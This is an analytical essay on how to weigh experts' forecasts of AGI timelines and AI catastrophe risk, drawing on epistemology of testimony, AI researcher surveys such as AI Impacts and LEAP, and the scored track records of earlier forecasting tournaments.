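He also shows that people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have had no contact. Imagine that millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one woman judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a passing chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because anyone could have predicted that the millions would agree with one another.

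### What AI forecasters share

Few AI forecasters copy a leader, but their opinions are probably not fully independent, because many of them work from the same public test results, extrapolate similar trends and know one another's arguments. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson should assume experts are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's view looks safer for a field as small as AGI forecasting.

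Forecasters who rely on the same data can make the same mistakes, even if each of them thinks carefully. Barnett gives the example of students who tend to get the same questions wrong, without copying, because their teacher explained some topics badly. If a popular test overstates what AI systems can do, everyone who relies on it will tend to expect AGI too soon. A similar problem may explain why nearly all the energy specialists underestimated how fast costs would fall.

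Shared arguments are harder to assess. Suppose one forecaster invents an argument that AGI is near, and a second finds it convincing. In Barnett's view, the second forecaster's agreement is evidence for the argument only if a bad argument would have been less likely to persuade them. A long-standing sceptic who examines the argument and changes their mind therefore adds much more than someone who has accepted every argument for short timelines so far, whose agreement adds very little.

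Social circles matter partly because people who find the case for imminent AGI persuasive are more likely to work on AGI. Forecasters may also hesitate to publish a date their friends would find silly. Jack Wright distinguishes two kinds of independence between experts, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. He argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they allow more varied criticism. Ten researchers in one laboratory could each decide for themselves and still all miss an objection that would be obvious to an economist.

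Forecasters who share data and training still disagree widely about AGI, so their opinions are far from completely dependent on one another. But the forecasters who agree may be the ones who share a method, so their agreement doesn't show that they reached their view independently.

A reader therefore has to guess the correlation, and her guess matters more than the exact number of experts. Ten researchers with a correlation of 0.1 would raise her estimate to 81 percent, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would raise it to only 28 percent.

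Barnett shows that if two reliable people have complementary strengths, so that they rarely err on the same question, their agreement can be stronger evidence than agreement between two people whose errors are independent. LeCun and Bengio's agreement that human-level machines are achievable is probably better evidence than agreement between two colleagues with the same outlook, but both men made their careers in neural networks and could share that field's blind spots.

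### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

All the calculations so far add an expert's statement to what the reader already believes. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks this is the wrong way to treat a real authority. Her view, which Lackey describes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, is adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. She holds that the authority's word replaces the reader's own reasons. The reader still has those reasons but no longer weighs them against what the authority says, much as a driver at a red light doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

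Raz argues that if an authority is wrong less often than I am, I would do better never to overrule it. Suppose I give its opinion extra weight but still overrule it now and then. I will make mistakes at its rate when I follow it, and at my own, higher rate when I overrule it.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. If the green light flashes 75 percent of the time, people tend to guess green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right on about 62.5 percent of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats choose green every time and are right on 75 percent.

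Lackey answers that a person could match the rats without setting any reasons aside, by giving the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs them. She also thinks people could do better than the rats by following an authority except when what it says is highly doubtful. But they can notice that a statement is doubtful only by comparing it with other things they know. Zagzebski accepts that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognise the prescription as absurd only by using the reasons that the doctor's word was supposed to replace. The replacement view also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, which is normal in AI forecasting.

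Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisers, whose statements are evidence to weigh with everything else, sometimes very heavily. Some object that a complete novice has nothing to weigh a statement with, but she replies that even a novice can have evidence about whether the expert is reliable. In her view, a good adviser explains things clearly, answers questions and listens attentively. These skills are useful in a hospital, but they are weak evidence about a forecast, because a researcher who has them can easily be wrong about what will happen by 2035.

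Under Bayes' rule, replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment is a special case of adding the two together. If the expert has already taken account of everything the reader knows, and has done it better than she could, then the reader's own reasons have a likelihood ratio of 1 once she has heard the expert, as the agreement of Goldman's follower does, and she loses nothing by setting them aside. A patient with a common rash may be close to this position, but someone reading AGI forecasts is not, because Raz's argument starts from an authority that we know to be wrong less often than we are, and no one has shown that about anyone's dates for AGI.

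When an expert gives reasons for a conclusion, a reader may count the same reason twice. Suppose a reader finds a researcher's argument convincing and raises her probability for the conclusion from 10 to 18 percent. If she then doubles her odds again because the researcher believes the conclusion, she will reach 31 percent. She will have counted the argument twice, because it is the reason the researcher believes the conclusion.

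Now suppose our researcher said "likely" because of a timeline model he published in 2026. In the model, AGI requires about ten doublings of some measure of AI progress, and each doubling takes eight months, so AGI arrives in 2033. The reader checks the data and finds that the researcher entered six years of measurements as if they covered two. Each doubling really takes two years, which moves the date to 2046.

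Suppose a reader finds a data-entry mistake in an AI researcher's timeline model. If she follows Zagzebski, she can keep treating the researcher as an authority, in which case she shouldn't weigh the mistake against his conclusion. Or she can decide that he is no longer an authority, and lose the benefit of what he knows about the rest of the model. Zagzebski could perhaps reply that the researcher's authority covers AI but not data entry. That would work for this mistake, but many flaws in timeline models are likely to be doubtful assumptions about investment or chips, and it is much harder to say whether those fall within an AI researcher's authority.

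If she treats the researcher as an adviser, she can ask how much his statement should still change her estimate. If he relied entirely on the model, the mistake would have led him to say "likely" whether or not AGI was coming by 2035. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should go back to 10 percent. The mistake alone is no reason to go lower, because a bad argument for a claim isn't evidence against it. The corrected date of 2046 might be a reason to go lower if she accepts the rest of the model. If he also had other grounds for his view, such as unpublished results from his laboratory, she should stay somewhat above 10 percent.

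Raz's argument still gives her a reason to be careful, since people who think they have caught an expert in a mistake have often misunderstood something. If she thinks there is only an even chance that the flaw is real, her estimate should be about 14 percent, halfway between 10 and 18. She could also ask the researcher about the apparent flaw.

The flaw's effect on her estimate depends on what the other nine researchers relied on. If they all took their forecasts from the same model, she discards all ten forecasts and returns to 10 percent. If each researcher reached the conclusion independently, she discards only one forecast, and her estimate falls from 99 percent to 98.

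## What surveys of AI experts measure

A reader who can't judge individual researchers can follow the typical view of a few thousand of them only if that view stays much the same across different wordings of the question and different samples. The typical forecast for the date of AGI isn't that stable, since a change of wording can move it by more than half a century. Answers about whether AI could cause a catastrophe are somewhat steadier.

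### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the earlier polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

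AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of such surveys. It emails researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. It kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but made the definition harder to meet: machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to take over every occupation. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, with these results:

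| Answers gathered | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing all tasks | Even chance of machines doing all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

(The first summary of the 2022 round, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059 rather than 2060.)

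AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the project invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of six conferences and journals. The project received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

Between the first and fourth rounds of the survey, the expected wait for machines that can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed between those rounds, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

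Each of these dates comes from an average of the respondents' forecasts, not from the middle respondent's answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that each person gives three points, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent. The project fits a smooth curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. This keeps information about how unsure people are, but it can produce a date that hardly anyone believes in. If half of the respondents were certain that the machines would arrive by 2030 and the other half were certain of a date after 2100, the average would stay at 50 percent for the seventy years in between, when no one expected them to arrive.

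### How the wording changes the answer

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so for any year:

P(machines can do all occupations by then) ≥ P(machines can do all tasks by then)

The researchers' answers break this rule in every round of the survey. In the latest round, the date for occupations was 56 years later than the date for tasks. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people. But random assignment also means the two groups should hold similar views, so the gap must come from the questions.

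The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition may account for part of it. A surgeon's job, for example, arguably includes combining tasks and taking responsibility for the result, as well as doing each task. Respondents also considered particular occupations before estimating a date for all of them, which may have brought hard cases to mind. Either explanation could justify a gap of a few years, but not one of 56 years.

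Newspapers usually quote the earlier date. AI Impacts warned in 2022 that its headline figure left out the occupations question, which had led to much later estimates in 2016. A later AI Impacts reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled both questions and recommended giving two points instead of a single year. By that analysis, the surveyed researchers gave full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

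Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for a year or a probability. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some respondents how long it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 50 percent, and the median answer was 40 years. It asked others for the chance within 40 years, and the median answer was 30 percent. People who already had a probability in mind for each date would have given matching answers to the two questions. AI Impacts now asks each question of a different group and averages the results. This keeps either question from dominating, but it gives no reason to think that the truth lies in the middle.

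The largest known effect of this kind appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on existential risk. The institute asked members of the public, not AI researchers or superforecasters, how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

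Only one of the two versions came with examples of rare events, so some of the difference in answers may come from the examples, which encourage people to think in millions, rather than from the format. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. Many people probably use 5 percent to mean "unlikely", without having compared it with 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Few people can have meant 1 in 15 million by 2100 either, since that amounts to about one extinction every billion years, which is longer than animals have existed.

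AI specialists have more practice with probabilities, so their answers may not move as far. But the experiment shows that a median of 5 percent can come from people who have no settled opinion.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to map the views of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public through monthly surveys. It launched with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, while AI Impacts draws up a new list of researchers for each round. The institute will be able to score the answers to many of LEAP's questions within a few years.

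*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

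It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it won't. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall probability:

P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

P(AGI by 2065) ≈ 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

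LEAP's definition is in most respects easier to satisfy than AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a person. LEAP's experts nevertheless gave a later date than the 2042 that AI Impacts' respondents had given 16 months before. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's definition requires a product on sale that most panelists accept as AGI, while AI Impacts' requires only that the system be feasible. The two surveys also had different respondents, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the sample.

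### When a share of votes became a probability

A dispute over LEAP's first wave showed how much the published account of a survey result can differ from what the survey asked. The institute gave panelists three descriptions of AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. It then asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP's panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened.

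The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28 percent "slow". In its November 2025 announcement, the institute presented these figures as chances, saying that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario.

Critics on an online forum first objected that panelists could not reject all three descriptions. Even the slow one included AI that could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expected much less progress still had to treat "slow" as the best match. The answers could therefore show at most which description panelists thought would come closest, not whether they expected any of them to come true.

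A more basic objection was that a share of votes isn't a probability. Imagine two panelists who both answer 23 percent for "rapid". One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 percent of her colleagues to overestimate it and choose "rapid". The other thinks there is a 23 percent chance of changes so dramatic that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. Their answers count the same in the published average, even though the first panelist thinks the rapid scenario almost impossible and the second gives it nearly one chance in four.

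The blogger titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A commenter added that Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, after the date of the "slow" scenario.

One of the report's authors, speaking for himself and not for the institute, defended most of the design. More scenarios, he said, would have made the survey longer and tired the respondents, which also lowers the quality of answers. He thought panelists could understand that "best matching" covered worlds slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one. He argued that asking people to predict the panel's later verdict also lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer, and he cited research on pooling people's predictions of one another's judgments. He added that LEAP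 asks many kinds of question so that the forecast doesn't depend on any single one. He agreed at once that the words "best matching" should have appeared in the results, but he still defended presenting the results as probabilities.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had reworded the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is accurate but much harder to use, since a government can't learn from it how likely rapid progress is. The defence gives a reason for asking the question in this form but no way to turn the answer into a probability. That would require knowing how unanimous each panelist expected the vote to be.

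The 2026 AGI question doesn't have this problem. It is also about the panel's later opinion, but respondents give the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so an answer of 80 percent is a probability.

Good Judgment also complained about LEAP's summaries. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how others describe superforecasters. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that a blog post on the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more confident that AI would match them at forecasting than the full report did.

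### Who is asked, and who replies

In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not reply, so the share among all those invited could in principle be anywhere from 5 percent, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 95 percent, if all of them did.

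The truth is very unlikely to be near either end. Suppose that researchers who see a risk that large are twice as likely to reply as the rest. Then w, their true share among those invited, satisfies:

2w / (2w + (1 − w)) = 0.51

This gives a true share of about 34 percent, so even if worried people were considerably more likely than others to reply, about a third of the field would still give a risk of 10 percent or more. If worried people were half as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 68 percent.

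*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked for nonresponse bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but the check covered only characteristics known for everyone on the list, and nobody knew what the people who didn't reply thought about AI. Researchers could leave less room for this bias by inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person more to raise the response rate.

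A survey with a low response rate is still much better than one with no fixed list of people to contact. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the organisers found people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Palisade acknowledges all three problems. The interviews are useful for the reasons people give for their views, but they provide almost no evidence of how common those views are inside the companies.

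The choice of whom to invite affects a survey's results even if everyone replies. AI Impacts invites people who have published at particular venues, where the leading AI companies have been publishing less. AI Impacts therefore thinks that researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented. Sarma and colleagues worry instead that surveys of a field may include too many people who are optimistic about its potential.

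Other groups give different dates for AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a median best guess of 2032. The respondents were 111 national security practitioners and policymakers who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their median is 18 years earlier than LEAP's, though both surveys began in the same spring. Few of the respondents build AI systems, so their date deserves less weight than their views on escalation between states.

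LEAP partly tests whether experts' forecasts depend on their field. In its first three waves, the institute compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists question by question. The differences were statistically significant in 32 of 408 comparisons, or about 8 percent, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. This is evidence against the popular idea that economists are more sceptical about AI than AI companies' enthusiastic employees. But only 20 panelists worked for the five leading AI companies that the institute listed, too few to rule out a real difference between them and the rest of the panel.

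### What holds across wordings

Most AI researchers do not treat the risk of an AI catastrophe as negligible, and this finding has held across several wordings of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey asked about outcomes similar to extinction in four different questions. The median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2022 found a lower median of 2 percent on a similar question.

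The median answer to the general version of the question was 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few respondents change their minds, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. With the versions of the question combined, 51 percent of the 2024 respondents answered 10 percent or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5 percent instead of 10, the combined median would have fallen below 10 percent. The 2024 mean, about 18 percent, is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

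LEAP's experts also gave risks well above zero for a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which covers the May and June wave, reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. For the years to 2030 alone, the same experts gave 0.08 percent in the slow case, so they were evidently willing to use numbers far below 1 percent when they thought a risk was that small.

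However, AI Impacts' four questions all asked for percentages, so the agreement among the answers doesn't show how researchers would respond if asked for odds and given the chance of a lightning strike for comparison. An estimate of 5 or 10 percent also doesn't mean that researchers think about extinction much. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Someone can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about false information, which 83 percent of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 considered a substantial or extreme concern.

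Researchers not only disagree with one another about whether high-level machine intelligence will turn out well, but are also individually unsure. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good ones. A reader who defers to these researchers has to accept their uncertainty too, and cannot cite them to support confidence in either direction.

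The dates depend too much on a question's wording for anyone to defer to one of them, but changes in the dates are more informative. If a wording makes everybody's answer twenty years too late in both 2023 and 2024, the difference between the two years' answers is still correct. From 2022 to 2024, the date for all tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 66 years earlier, so researchers came to expect faster progress, whichever question they answered. From 2016 to 2022, the two dates moved in opposite directions, which is a reason not to infer a trend from those years.

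Some of the change could come from differences in who replied. AI Impacts drew respondents from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, and the date for all tasks shifted most between those two surveys. It used six venues again in 2024, and both dates still moved earlier, by 5 and 18 years.

LEAP surveys the same people more than once, so its results can separate changes of mind from changes in who answered. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, participants rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 74 percent stayed within one point of their earlier answer,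 15 percent rose by more than one point, and 11 percent fell by more than one point.

A shift like this shows that something changed the panelists' minds, but it doesn't show that their new answers are more accurate. It also isn't a reason to expect another shift in the same direction, because if the panelists could foresee that next year's evidence would raise their estimates, they should have raised them already. If they were responding to new AI systems that a reader has already taken into account, she shouldn't adjust her own estimate to follow theirs.

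## How forecasts about AI fared once they could be checked

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the dates that have passed so far were too early. Researchers have also scored forecasts of smaller steps, such as how well a language model would do in a mathematics exam. In 2022, by contrast, most forecasters expected AI to improve at exams more slowly than it did.

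### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from literature published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median expert's year if the source was a poll.

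Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing, and that recent predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. They also rejected the claim, popular as a joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

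The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight entries. That label, which 62 predictions carry, seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons, as well as lay people who relied on experts. An expert who used a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that the finding was an error.

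Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's profession:

| Who made the prediction | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions differ, although the data are sparse, and the difference doesn't show that any group knew more than the others. AI Impacts thinks that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Either effect would make the published dates too early on average. AI Impacts still considers such predictions potentially fairly informative.

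The failed predictions prove less than they seem to, because only people who expected a fairly short wait could have made them. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had failed, but a 1980 prediction that it would take 200 years could not yet have failed. Until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can turn out to be too early but never too late. The paper still shows that informed people disagreed by decades and that "about twenty years" has long been a popular answer. That is a fair reason to distrust a twenty-year forecast given without an argument.

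### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of smaller steps can err in either direction. In December 2018, Metaculus and the AI Index began a year-long tournament with 100 questions about AI, which attracted 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the forecasters' average Brier score on the questions settled by then was 0.146, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. But that baseline is easy to beat, and a person who assumed that recent trends would continue might have done just as well.

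Philip Tetlock and his colleagues set a harder test in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers' call for participants, described questions with time ranges of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

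Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then grouped superforecasters with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later, the groups saw one another's forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. They could not do that for 2100, so on the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

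*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came about:

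| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

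Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

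In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of the field, but they could also come from optimism about the technology they work on, which happened to be more accurate for AI in those years.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

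However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but no evidence that they beat extending the trend.

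The most important result for speculative forecasts is that people who had forecast the early 2020s well were not consistently more or less worried about the rest of the century than those who had forecast badly. The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

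A weak link could have gone undetected, because with about 169 people, chance alone will often produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, and a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. But a link that weak would do little to help someone decide whom to believe.

### Weighting experts by their scores

The finding is a problem for an attractive way to combine experts' opinions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, and the experts do not. Risk analysts have used it for subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions, where they also lack data on the event they most want to predict.

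For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value with even chances on each side, and a high value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45 percent between the low and the middle, 45 percent between the middle and the high, and 5 percent above the high. The expert's weight is:

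weight = calibration score × information score

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those proportions by at least as much by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so that experts can't get a large weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

In an invented example, two experts each answer ten test questions. The first expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. The second's contain 0, 3, 3 and 4, meaning the truth was above his "high" value four times. Cooke's formula gives the first expert a calibration score of about 0.68 and the second about 0.008. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert's opinion counts more than 80 times as much.

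Something similar looks feasible for AI. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that respondents to their survey expected many AI milestones within a decade, so the results would eventually provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. But the method works only if people who do well on the test questions also do well on the question of interest. Sarma and colleagues call the use of track records for long-range questions an open problem, and the tournament shows why. For any set of weights:

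weighted average = plain average + Cov(w, p) / w̄

Here p is a participant's estimate of some risk, w is that participant's weight, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov(w, p) is the covariance, which measures whether people with larger weights tend to give larger estimates. If accuracy is unrelated to views about the long run, the covariance is zero and the weighted average equals the plain average.

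In the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median domain expert put it at 3 percent. The two groups were about equally accurate when tested, so weighting each group by its accuracy would give each about half the weight. The combined forecast would be about 1.7 percent, the same as averaging the two figures without using the test results.

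Weighting individuals by Cooke's method would probably give a different number, because the weights are so unequal that a few participants can dominate the result. But if accuracy is unrelated to views about the long run, those few could as easily come from either camp, and the new number would be due to luck.

Questions about AI are arguably a better test of forecasts of AI risk than questions about the price of hydrogen. On the four AI outcomes, the experts clearly did better than the superforecasters, giving each outcome a probability 2.2 to 3.7 times as high. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflected a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, the evidence would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

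Even the larger figure would be evidence about how well each group predicts test scores. That is relevant to when AGI might arrive, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would survive its arrival, which was a large part of what the two groups disagreed about. To choose between them on that question, Cooke's method would need test questions about what happens once AI systems surpass people, and nobody can settle any of those yet.

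### Newer forecasts and their results

Forecasters have predicted benchmarks better since 2022, at least over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was far more bullish than the typical researcher.

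| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end-2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
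| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The forecasters were too cautious about Cybench and OSWorld and too hopeful about SWE-bench Verified. They also greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

After a year of results, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 had been slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three years of tournament results had likewise shown no clear link between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

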